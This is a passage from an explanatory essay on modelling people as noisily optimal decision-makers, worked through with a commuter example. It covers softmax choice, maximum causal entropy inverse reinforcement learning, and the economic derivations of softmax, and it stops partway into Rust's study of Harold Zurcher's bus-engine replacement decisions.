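# Modelling people as noisily optimal decision-makers: what the noise term can and cannot capture

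## What does it mean to model a person as noisily optimal?

A noisily optimal model describes a person who usually takes the best available action but occasionally, at random, takes a worse one. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use such models to predict what people with known preferences will do, and to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In machine learning, the second use is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

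The model includes randomness because nobody behaves perfectly, and a model that allowed no mistakes could not explain even one. The randomness is also the hardest part of the model to interpret, because someone who takes the slow road to work may have made a mistake or may like the view.

### A commute as a Markov decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of states the person can be in, actions they can take, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

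Suppose a commuter at home in the morning is choosing how to get to work. Arriving is worth 5 points, and every ten minutes of travel subtracts 1. These values make up the reward function, which represents what the commuter cares about. Driving takes thirty minutes, so its reward is 5 − 3 = 2. The commuter can instead walk ten minutes to the station. Half the time, the express is running and takes twenty minutes. Otherwise, the commuter has to choose between a slow train, which takes forty minutes, and a bus, which takes fifty.

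A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two examples are "always drive" and "walk to the station, and if there is no express, toss a coin between the slow train and the bus."

To compare driving with walking to the station, work backwards. With the express running, the station is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Without it, the slow train gives 1 and the bus gives 0, so a sensible commuter gets 1. On average the station is worth 2, and the walk costs 1, which leaves 1 for the train option. Driving is worth 2. These are the optimal action values, or Q-values: the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting optimally from then on. In general,

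Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards for every step they lie in the future. The figures above use γ = 1, which is reasonable for one morning. With γ = 0.9 the train option would drop to −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, while driving would stay at 2 because its whole reward comes in the first step.

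An optimal commuter with these rewards drives every single day. Real commuters don't.

### Softmax choice

The standard repair is to let the commuter choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / the sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over all available actions b

This is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists it as one of the three standard models of behaviour in IRL, along with strict optimality and the maximum causal entropy model described below.

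The inverse temperature β sets the noise level. If driving has value 2 and the alternative has value 1, the commuter drives 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Some papers use α instead of β, and others divide the values by a temperature, so a larger number means more noise.

For a given β, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the gap between their values, and equal exp(β × gap). At β = 1, a person is 2.7 times as likely to choose the better action when the other is one point worse, and 148 times as likely when it is five points worse. The model therefore assumes that people make large mistakes much less often than small ones, which could be false. For example, somebody who stops paying attention one morning in ten, and then picks blindly, makes large mistakes as often as small ones.

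β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward. If the analyst counts single minutes instead of tens, every value grows tenfold, and β = 0.1 now describes the same commuter that β = 1 did before. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, draws the consequence: choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale, so a claim about the right noise level is empty until somebody fixes the scale.

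Researchers don't agree on what β measures, either. For Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, it is how deterministic the person's actions are, which is a fact about the person. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that put softmax choice at the centre of IRL, treat it as the observer's degree of confidence that the person can pick good actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) connects it to satisficing, which means settling for good enough: the further below the best possible average a person is content to land, the lower their β. The softmax commuter lands 0.27 points below the best at β = 1 and 0.05 below at β = 3. (Why the exponential and not some other curve is a separate matter, with several competing answers.)

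Softmax over optimal values describes a person who may err at any step but plans as though they will make no later errors. At β = 1, the commuter takes the bus 27% of the time when they find no express at the station. Yet the train option's value of 1 assumes that they would always take the slow train in that situation. If they allowed for their own later errors, the station without the express would be worth 0.73, and the train option 0.87.

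### The maximum causal entropy model

Another model builds the later noise into the values. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the principle behind it, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equations step by step. The person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their own choices. Entropy measures how evenly someone spreads their choices: it is 0 when they always do the same thing and log n when they pick evenly among n actions. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step takes into account only what the person knows by then. With the bonus weighted by 1/β, the solution is again a softmax, but over different action values, which satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

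Qsoft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of Vsoft(s′) over possible next states s′

Vsoft(s) = (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(β Qsoft(s, a)) over all actions a

The only change from the ordinary equation is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. At β = 1, the station without the express now has a value of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, made up of 0.73 of average reward and 0.58 of entropy. The train option then has a value of 1.16, so the commuter drives 70% of the time instead of 73%.

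The difference can be much larger than three percentage points. Suppose action L ends the problem with a reward of 1, while action R gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with four actions worth 0.8 each. Take β = 1 and no discounting. The optimal values of L and R are 1 and 0.8, so under softmax over optimal values the person picks L about 55% of the time. Under the maximum causal entropy model, R is worth 0.8 + log 4 = 2.19, and the person picks L only about 23% of the time. Both models approach optimal behaviour as β grows, but the causal entropy model does so more slowly. At β = 10, the person picks L 88% of the time under softmax over optimal values and 65% of the time under the causal entropy model. Below β ≈ 7, the causal entropy model has the person picking R more often than L, even though L is better.

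Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of choosing an outcome rather than having the same outcome imposed. This seems reasonable if the four actions are four different restaurants, but if they are four adjacent parking spaces, the bonus arises only because the analyst listed them as separate actions. Softmax over optimal values has the same problem within a single step. In Pitis's example, a chatbot has eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another, and softmax puts 91% of the probability on those ten.

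The predictions of softmax over optimal values also depend on how the analyst divides up a decision. If the person chooses among all five endings of the L and R example at once, softmax gives L a probability of 23%. If the analyst splits the same decision into two stages, it gives L 55%. The maximum causal entropy model gives 23% either way.

Skalse and Abate defend the entropy bonus as a rough picture of limited rationality. In their example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes, because the faster route goes wrong if they miss a connection. The bonus captures this only partly. The soft value of a state is never lower than the value of its best action, so a state where a mistake would be disastrous gets no penalty, only a smaller bonus than a state where mistakes matter less.

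### Whole trajectories

Some authors define a probability distribution over entire trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) instead of modelling each step. Each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). Gleave and Toyer show that this is equivalent to the maximum causal entropy model when actions have deterministic outcomes. The L and R example has five trajectories. L has weight e¹ and each of the others has weight e^0.8, so L has probability 23% and each of the others 19%. L is the most likely trajectory, but the person goes right about 77% of the time because the other four trajectories all start with R.

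The equivalence fails when outcomes are uncertain. In an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify from Ziebart's thesis, a safe path leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. On average the shortcut is worth −49.5. If every trajectory is weighted by its chance of occurring times exp(its reward), with β = 1 and no discounting, the safe path has weight e, the successful shortcut has weight e/2, and the failed shortcut has a weight of practically zero. So a third of all travellers take the shortcut, and virtually all of them reach the goal. No policy could produce this result, because travellers can't control whether the shortcut succeeds. The soft Bellman equations average over the shortcut's two outcomes before exponentiating, so they give the shortcut a probability close to zero.

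### Predicting behaviour and inferring preferences

The model takes a reward function and returns a probability for each action. It can also be used in reverse to infer a person's reward function from their actions, and Bayes' rule is the natural tool for this.

Suppose an observer knows all the travel times but not whether the commuter minds driving. On one hypothesis only time matters, and the action values are 2 for driving and 1 for the train. On the other, the stress of driving costs two further points, which makes the values 0 and 1. The observer starts at even odds and assumes β = 1. One morning the commuter takes the train. The probability of that is 27% if only time matters and 73% if driving is stressful, so the observer's belief in the stress hypothesis becomes

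(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second train journey raises it to 88%. If the observer had assumed β = 3, one journey would have been enough to reach 95%, and at β = 0 the observer would learn nothing from any number of journeys. The assumed noise level therefore also determines how strongly each action counts as evidence. Strict optimality is the extreme case, in which one train journey permanently rules out the hypothesis that the commuter cares only about time.

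Ramachandran and Amir set up the general version. They multiply the softmax probabilities of all the observed actions and weight the product by a prior over reward functions. This gives a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods returned a single one. They wanted a distribution because several quite different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. The prior can include existing knowledge, for instance that most states matter little and a few are goals. To test the method, they simulated one agent that had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimum and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell (2000). This is encouraging because neither agent was built as a softmax chooser, but the test only compared two methods on simulated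 agents and involved no people.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each action is an independent draw. Suppose the commuter's car is in the garage for a week with a broken gearbox. All five train journeys that week have the same cause, but the observer counts them as five separate pieces of evidence and raises their belief in the stress hypothesis from 50% to 99.3%.

The method also assumes that the person is only trying to collect reward. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, those who were showing entered from the side that made the goal's location clearer an average of 1.8 times out of three, against 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. An observer who assumes plain reward-seeking would take such detours for noise or a preference for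 certain squares.

Maximum likelihood, the other common way to infer rewards from behaviour, looks for the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Gleave and Toyer describe the procedure for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the motorway and minutes on foot. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, solves the soft Bellman equations, and compares the average features of the resulting behaviour with those in the data. If real drivers spend less time on motorways than the simulated ones, it lowers the motorway weight. It repeats this process until the averages match.

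Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the trajectory form of the model and drivers' actual routes, then used the fitted model to predict drivers' destinations from the first part of a trip. The most likely route under their model shared 79% of its length with the route the driver took. A softmax over action values reached 77% and assuming the fastest route reached 72%, so the choice of noise model made little difference to route prediction. Later versions of the method, which Gleave and Toyer review, scaled up to simulated robots with continuous movements, mostly by assuming that the outcome of every action is certain.

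Baker and colleagues used the same mathematics for a different purpose, to test whether ordinary people reason backwards like this when they watch somebody move. Sixteen participants saw short animations of a dot crossing a small maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Their ratings closely matched Bayesian inference. For example, when the dot walked round a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal just behind the gap as less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone straight through. The model that fitted best used β = 2 and allowed the goal to change along the way. The study is good evidence that observers expect others to be roughly optimal, but it does not test whether they are, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

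The simplest case of all has one step and two options. Show a person two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. The softmax rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and developers of language models use it to turn people's comparisons into a reward function for training. A comparison has no later step, so optimal and soft action values are equal and the two noise models are identical. At β = 1, a one-point gap means that 73% of judgements favour the better answer, as in the commuter example. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends the idea by treating many kinds of human feedback as softmax choices from a set of options.

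### What the noise might stand for

Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. A model that allows her only one fixed goal can explain the turn only as noise, with a low β. A model that allows changing goals or errands can explain the same steps with much less noise. The estimate of β therefore depends on what the analyst left out of the model, and a low estimate can reflect erratic movement, a change of goal or an unnoticed errand.

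The commuter whose values favour driving may take the train one Tuesday because of something the observer cannot see, such as the car being in the garage for repairs. Economists represent this as a shock, an unseen amount added to the value of each action on each occasion. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shocks with one particular distribution produce the same behaviour as the maximum causal entropy model, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two. The commuter may instead have a lasting taste that nobody measured, such as liking to read on the train. In that case, the reward function is wrong because it omits a preference that made the train the right choice.

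The randomness could also come from the commuter's own thinking. On two identical mornings, the same person might weigh the options slightly differently and make a different choice.

Attitude to risk is another possible explanation. Taking the train is a gamble on the express, so its value of 1 is an average. Someone who hates uncertainty will take the train less often than the model predicts, and someone who enjoys a gamble will take it more often. Limited information could also explain the choice. The commuter may have heard, wrongly, that the motorway was closed, and chosen well given what they believed.

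Finally, the commuter may be making a systematic error, such as believing every day that the walk to the station takes two minutes. Softmax choice handles this poorly because it draws each morning's choice independently, so the train has the same 27% probability on Friday whatever the commuter did from Monday to Thursday. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) replaces these daily draws with a single random draw of a whole policy, which the person then keeps, so Monday's mistake helps to predict Tuesday's.

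## Why is softmax used, and what does each justification assume?

Softmax is one of many rules under which a person chooses better actions more often. It is popular partly because it is convenient, but researchers have also derived it from four different starting points: consistency between choices, shocks that only the chooser sees, the observer's ignorance, and the effort of gathering information. β means something different in each derivation.

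### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the oldest of these derivations in 1959. It contains no theory of what goes on in a person's head and only concerns how choices from one set of options relate to choices from another. Suppose a commuter who can drive or take the train drives three times as often. Luce's axiom requires that they still drive three times as often as they take the train after a bus service opens, whatever share the bus wins. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write this as

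P(x from A) / P(y from A) = P(x from B) / P(y from B)

for any two sets A and B that both contain x and y. Economists call the property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

To get from there to softmax, take one option, say the train, as a benchmark, and let the weight w(x) of each option be the odds of choosing it over the train. By the axiom these odds are the same in every set, so the weight belongs to the option alone. Within a set, the probabilities are proportional to the weights and add up to one:

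P(x) = w(x) / the sum of w(y) over all available options y

Every positive number is the exponential of something, so w(x) can be written as exp(u(x)), which gives softmax.

That last step only changes the notation. Luce's axiom does not connect choices to rewards, so getting the softmax used in IRL also requires u(x) to equal β times a reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) presents this as a further assumption. It amounts to requiring that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The odds for a two-point difference must then be the square of the odds for a one-point difference, and only an exponential has this property. A commuter who chose in direct proportion to reward would also satisfy Luce's axiom. If driving were worth 2 and the train 1, they would drive 67% of the time. But if their employer started paying a ten-point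 bonus for turning up, however they travelled, they would drive 52% of the time. The bonus would not change a softmax commuter's choice probabilities.

On this account, β is the sensitivity of choice to value, which is how *The anatomy of choice* also describes it. The argument doesn't explain why a person has a particular sensitivity.

Data from a single set of options can never contradict Luce's axiom, because setting u(x) to the logarithm of each option's choice probability fits any positive probabilities. Testing the axiom requires choices from several overlapping sets. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) points out that the classical tests need data on every possible set or every possible pair, which real datasets rarely contain. It gives conditions that work for any collection of sets.

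### Random utility with Gumbel shocks

The economist Daniel McFadden started from a person who makes no mistakes. His econometric treatment dates from McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, later restated it for people choosing a home. The utility of each option is

U(a) = V(a) + ε(a)

where the observer can work out V(a) but not the shock ε(a). The person sees both and picks the option with the highest total. The shocks are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

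P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

The highest total utility is below some number t only if every option's utility is below t. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds up what is inside them:

P(maximum ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−βt) × the sum of exp(βV(a))) = exp(−exp(−β(t − M)))

M = (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(βV(a)) over all options a

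So the maximum also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by M. An unshifted Gumbel shock has mean 0.577/β, so the expected maximum is M + 0.577/β. The log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equations comes from this expected maximum. Analysts usually drop the constant because it is the same for every option.

The choice probabilities are the derivatives of M, the expected maximum. If V(a) rises by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by the same amount when the person picks a and doesn't change otherwise, so M rises at a rate equal to the probability of choosing a. Differentiating M with respect to V(a) gives exp(βV(a)) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is softmax. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) note in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that the derivative of the expected maximum gives the choice probabilities for other distributions of shocks too. Independent Gumbel shocks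 are special because they make M a log-sum.

For the commuter at β = 1, M is 2.31, although driving every day is worth only 2. The extra 0.31 comes from choosing after seeing each morning's shocks. The visible value of the commuter's choices averages 1.73, and the other 0.58 comes from shocks that favoured whatever they chose. That 0.58 is also the entropy of a 73–27 split. The entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model can therefore represent utility that the person receives but the observer cannot see. Rust built this interpretation into models of sequential choice. On mornings when the commuter takes the train, they have a good reason to, because the train's shock is on average 1.31 points higher than usual.

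β now measures how little the unseen part of utility varies. The variance of each shock is π²/(6β²), as *High-Dimensional Linear Preference Model* notes, so the standard deviation is 1.28 points at β = 1, or about thirteen minutes of travel, and about four minutes at β = 3. The same paper also treats β as the amount of information available in a market. That is a different justification, and it doesn't follow from the Gumbel one.

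Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason for the shocks to be Gumbel. Normally distributed shocks, which might seem more natural, give a different model, called probit. With at least three options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed shocks that leads to softmax. One argument for it is that shares don't change if every option comes in the same number of copies. The best of k copies of an option again has a Gumbel shock, shifted up by (log k)/β, so all options gain equally. Only Gumbel shocks keep shares unchanged for every number of copies. The shift becomes a problem when only some options have copies, because it raises their shares relative to the others.

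### Maximum entropy and satisficing

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives softmax from what an observer doesn't know. Suppose the observer knows only that the commuter's choices are worth, on average, ε points less than the best option. Many sets of probabilities usually fit that description. For example, suppose driving is worth 2, the train is worth 1, and we add a third option, cycling, worth 0. If ε is 0.5, the average must be 1.5. The commuter could drive half the time and take the train the other half, or drive 75% of the time and cycle 25%.

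Jeon, Milli and Dragan, who wrote the paper, choose the distribution with the most entropy, on the grounds that any other would build in information that the observer doesn't have. To find it, maximise the entropy while holding the average reward at its required level and the sum of the probabilities at one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

−log p(a) − 1 + β r(a) + κ = 0

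where β and κ are the multipliers for the two constraints. It follows that p(a) is proportional to exp(β r(a)), and β takes whatever value produces the right average. In the example, β is 0.83 and the commuter drives 62% of the time, takes the train 27% and cycles just under 12%. At ε = 1, which is what the commuter would lose by choosing completely at random, β is 0.

β is therefore a translation of the loss that the person tolerates. With only two options, the maximum-entropy step does no work: if the train is one point worse than driving and the average loss is 0.27, the commuter must be taking the train 27% of the time.

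The derivation is only loosely linked to satisficing. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, described a person who accepts any option above some threshold. A commuter with a threshold of 1 would sometimes take the train but would never cycle. The derivation instead sets a target for the average, so the commuter can sometimes cycle if they drive often enough to make up for it.

Maximum entropy is also a principle about what an observer should believe, and it gives no reason to think that people randomise in this way. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain that the same formula solves two problems. One is to maximise entropy for a fixed average reward, which is a principle for estimation. The other, which they develop, is to maximise average reward for a fixed entropy, which describes a decision-maker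 with limited capacity.

### Reward minus the cost of information

Ortega and Braun begin with a person who has a habit, described by probabilities p0(a), and can move away from it only with effort. They assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions, so the cost is −(1/β) × log of the probability. The person then chooses new probabilities p to maximise

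the average of U(a) − (1/β) × the average of log(p(a)/p0(a))

with both averages taken over p. The same calculus as before gives

p(a) proportional to p0(a) × exp(β U(a))

If the habit favours no option, this is softmax. At β = 0 the person sticks to the habit, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify softmax in IRL this way, describing a person who starts out indifferent and can spend limited energy investigating the options.

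An old objection to theories of this kind is that working out the best trade-off between thinking and reward is harder than finding the best action. Ortega and Braun reply that the person need not reason about the trade-off at all. They can draw options at random, remember the best so far and stop when their time runs out, with β corresponding to the number of draws. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between softmax and this kind of search shrinks exponentially as the number of draws increases. However, when the number of draws is large, both rules put nearly all the probability on the best option, so the theorem gives little support for using softmax to model people who make a lot of mistakes. The search depends only on how the options rank, whereas softmax depends on the size of the gap between them. With two random draws from car and train, the commuter ends up on the train 25%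 of the time, whether the train is one point worse or ten.

Matějka and McKay's version, rational inattention, has a clearer story about where the mistakes come from. The person doesn't know today's values. They have prior beliefs, and before acting they can ask any questions they like at a price. Each unit of uncertainty they remove, measured as a reduction in entropy, costs λ, which makes the total cost proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. It never pays to distinguish between two answers that lead to the same action, so the problem reduces to choosing how likely each action should be in each possible situation. The solution is

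P(a) = P0(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / the sum of P0(b) exp(v(b)/λ) over all available actions b

Here v(a) is the true value today and P0(a) is how often the person chooses a on average, across all the situations they think possible. β is 1/λ, so a high β means that attention takes little effort. Unlike Ortega and Braun's habit, which is given in advance, P0 is part of the solution. If the options look alike beforehand, P0 is the same for all of them and the formula reduces to plain softmax.

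Otherwise prior beliefs can have a large effect. Suppose that each morning either the car or the train is one point better, that the car is better on 60% of mornings, and that λ = 1. The formula then predicts that the commuter drives on 72% of mornings. They choose the better option 87% of the time when it is the car but only 52% of the time when it is the train, whereas plain softmax would give 73% in both cases. An observer who knew each morning's travel times and fitted plain softmax with an allowance for taste would wrongly conclude that the commuter likes driving for its own sake, by 0.93 points. If the car were better on more than 73% of mornings, checking would not be worth the effort, and the commuter would drive every morning.

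### The same data, different predictions

Suppose the commuter chooses between driving, worth 2, and the train, worth 1, and takes the train on 27% of mornings. All four accounts fit this behaviour. The commuter may have a sensitivity of 1, shocks with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, or a tolerance for losing 0.27 points a day. Or the two options may look alike in advance, and each yes-or-no question about them reduces the commuter's payoff by 0.69 points. More mornings of the same kind would not distinguish these accounts, but their predictions differ when circumstances change, as the following calculations show. In the second column of percentages, the gap between car and train is still one point, and the commuter can now also cycle, which they know to be worth 0.

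| Justification | What a high β means | Share of the train if the gap grows to 3 points | Share of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom, with u = β × reward | Choice is sensitive to reward | 5% | 9% |
| Gumbel shocks | Unseen utility varies little | 5%, or 27% if the shocks grow too | 9% |
| Satisficing | The person tolerates little loss | 9% | 4% |
| Rational inattention | Attention is cheap | 5%, or 27% with a fixed budget of attention | 0% |

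With Gumbel shocks, the effect of higher stakes depends on why the stakes rose. A bonus for punctuality widens the gap in value without changing the shocks, so the commuter chooses the train less often. But if the journey becomes three times as long, a crowded carriage is also three times as unpleasant, and the split may not change. If the noise comes from limited attention, the effect depends on how attention is limited. The commuter asks more questions when more is at stake if each question lowers utility by a fixed amount, but can't if the number of questions is fixed. Matějka and McKay warn that these two assumptions are no longer equivalent once the problem changes.

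Under satisficing, the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the gap. At a gap of ten points, the commuter would still take the train 2.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% at a fixed β. Small gaps cause a worse problem. If the gap is half a point, choosing at random loses only 0.25 points on average, so the commuter would have to choose the worse option more than half the time to lose exactly 0.27. The tolerated loss therefore makes sense only as an upper limit.

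Giving the commuter new information is another way to tell the accounts apart. An app with live travel times should remove many of the commuter's errors if they happen because attention takes effort, but it should make no difference if the randomness comes from things the commuter already knows, such as the car being in the garage.

Random utility and rational inattention overlap beyond softmax. Fosgerau and colleagues construct a matching measure of entropy for almost any joint distribution of shocks, including shocks correlated across options. This measure equals the average shock of the chosen option, and with independent Gumbel shocks it is ordinary entropy, apart from a constant. If the cost of information is based on the matching measure, the inattentive person's choice probabilities have the same form as the random utility model's, with prior beliefs appearing as fixed additions to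 the values. Correlated shocks correspond to information that bears on more than one option, as when a commuter learns something about both the car and the bus from a report of heavy traffic. The journal version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states the result for one given prior over the possible situations. So as long as beliefs stay the same, even the exact shape of the choice curve can't show whether a person has unseen reasons or pays limited attention.

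The restriction to one prior matters. In a random utility model, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular, but Matějka and McKay show that under rational inattention it can. In an adapted version of their example, a person chooses between a sure option worth ½ and a gamble that pays 1 in rare weather and 0 otherwise. If they are confident that the weather is ordinary, they take the sure option without checking the forecast. Checking becomes worthwhile if a third option is added that pays a large sum in ordinary weather and loses the same sum in rare weather. When the forecast predicts rare weather, the person may well take the gamble, which they never chose before.

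### Red bus, blue bus

Plain softmax with a fixed β always satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in Luce's sense, because the odds of two options depend only on their own values. People violate this condition, so softmax cannot fully describe their choices. Cundy and Filan list IIA among the principles that softmax violates, but this is incorrect under Luce's definition.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960, and his objection is now known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A commuter likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. Under IIA, the odds of car to red bus must stay at one to one. The odds of red bus to blue bus are also one to one, so each option gets a third. The car's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and with ten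 bus colours it would fall to 1/11. The sensible prediction is that the car keeps its half and the buses split the other half.

The fault also distorts inferred preferences. Suppose two identical trains leave from neighbouring platforms and the commuter thinks of them as one option. The commuter drives 73% of the time, which at β = 1 reflects a gap of one point. An observer who lists the trains separately infers a gap of 1.69 points from the same behaviour, and so overestimates how much the commuter prefers driving.

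In the random utility derivation, the problem comes from assuming that shocks are independent. Anything that makes the red bus attractive this morning, such as rain or a sore foot, makes the blue one attractive too. But the model draws a separate shock for each, so travelling by bus gets two chances at a high draw. McFadden accepts that IIA is implausible when shocks are related, but he values it because it makes estimation easier. If IIA holds, an analyst studying how households choose among all the dwellings in a city can compare each household's choice with a few dwellings picked at random and still estimate the preferences correctly.

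For other cases McFadden offers the nested logit model, which groups similar options and gives each group an index σ of how similar the unseen parts of its members are. With three equally good options, two of them buses, the car's share is

1 / (1 + 2^(1 − σ))

This is 1/3 at σ = 0, 41% at σ = 0.5, and approaches 1/2 as σ approaches 1. The analyst can estimate the index from data, but has to decide which options belong in the same group.

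### Near-identical paths

Robots that learn from people often run into this problem because they treat a person's movement as a softmax choice among whole trajectories. Bobu and colleagues describe two equally good paths round an obstacle, one on each side. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. Add two more paths on the right that differ only slightly from the first, and the probability of going left drops to 0.25. In a continuous space, some paths have more near-copies than others. A path that passes through a narrow gap between two obstacles has fewer, so softmax gives it too little probability.

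Their alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by the amount of company it has:

P(trajectory) proportional to exp(its reward) / its total similarity to all available trajectories

The similarity of two trajectories falls along a bell curve as the distance between their features, such as length or closeness to an obstacle, increases. Three near-copies on the right each get roughly a third of their usual weight, so the left path still has a probability of one half. If no two trajectories are similar, LESS gives the same probabilities as softmax.

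Bobu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 80 online participants, who chose a path across a small grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. In another group, which saw two extra paths on the right, 41% went left. For that group, softmax predicted 23%, which is clearly too low, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The evidence for LESS is weaker because only 37 people saw the extra paths, too few to rule out a model somewhere between the two. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

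LESS also changes how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Under softmax, a path with many near-copies has a low probability whatever the person wants, so the robot learns too little from it. It also learns too much from an unusual path. In simulations, the robot inferred the reward more accurately when its model matched the one that generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or softmax. This shows that using the correct model matters, but not which model describes people.

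In another test, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot could not consider every possible trajectory, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than softmax across samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but this advantage disappeared with larger samples. When the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, softmax was more consistent at the smallest sample size. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the test measured consistency, not accuracy. LESS also needs a list of features that captures what people regard as similar. The problem of similar options has since turned up in language models, as with the paraphrasing chatbot in Pitis's 2026 example.

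Ortega and Braun's formula can avoid the red-bus problem if the habit p0 assigns probability 1/2 to the car and 1/4 to each bus, but it doesn't explain why a person would start from those numbers, whereas rational inattention does. Matějka and McKay prove that if the person knows in advance that two options always have the same value, adding the duplicate leaves the probability of every other option unchanged. The person has nothing to learn by comparing the two buses and so treats them as one. This result requires the person to know that the buses are duplicates. If all three options look alike beforehand and might differ in value, the formula reduces to plain softmax, and on a day when all three are equally good, each is chosen with probability 1/3.

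Matějka and McKay also work through the cases in between, with a train worth ½ for certain and two buses that are each equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. If the buses always run at the same speed, the person takes a bus half the time. If their speeds are independent and getting information takes no effort, the person takes a bus 75% of the time, because at least one bus is fast that often. When getting information takes effort, the person takes a bus even more often, because they save effort by comparing the buses with each other and paying less attention to how they compare with the train. If one bus tends strongly enough to be fast when the other is slow, the person stops considering the train, even though on some days both buses are slow and the train would have been better.

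## Can the noise stand for factors and tastes the observer does not see?

The noise term can stand for factors and tastes the observer does not see if they change every time the person chooses. The best example is a 1987 study of a man who decided when to replace bus engines, where all of the noise stands for things he knew and the economist didn't. This reading fails when the unseen factor persists across choices, either because different people have different tastes or because one person keeps deviating in the same way.

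### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine and do routine maintenance or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, and replacing it too late risks breakdowns and annoyed passengers. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, asked whether Zurcher decided as an optimal planner would. Zurcher was a favourable case for finding optimal decisions because he had over 20 years of experience and could lose his job if he decided badly.

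Zurcher gave Rust his maintenance records from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust based his estimates on 104 buses, which provided 8,156 monthly decisions but only 60 engine replacements.

The state in Rust's MDP is the mileage since the last replacement, x. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which covers running costs and the expected cost of breakdowns. Replacing it costs RC plus c(0), and mileage starts again from zero. If mileage were all that mattered, the optimal policy would be to replace an engine once it reached a threshold mileage. Zurcher didn't follow such a policy, and across the whole fleet he replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

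An analyst could add a random error to the threshold rule, but Rust considers this inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher optimises and then that he randomly fails to. He proposes instead that Zurcher optimised using information missing from the records. The rewards become

keep: −c(x) + ε(keep)

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε(replace)

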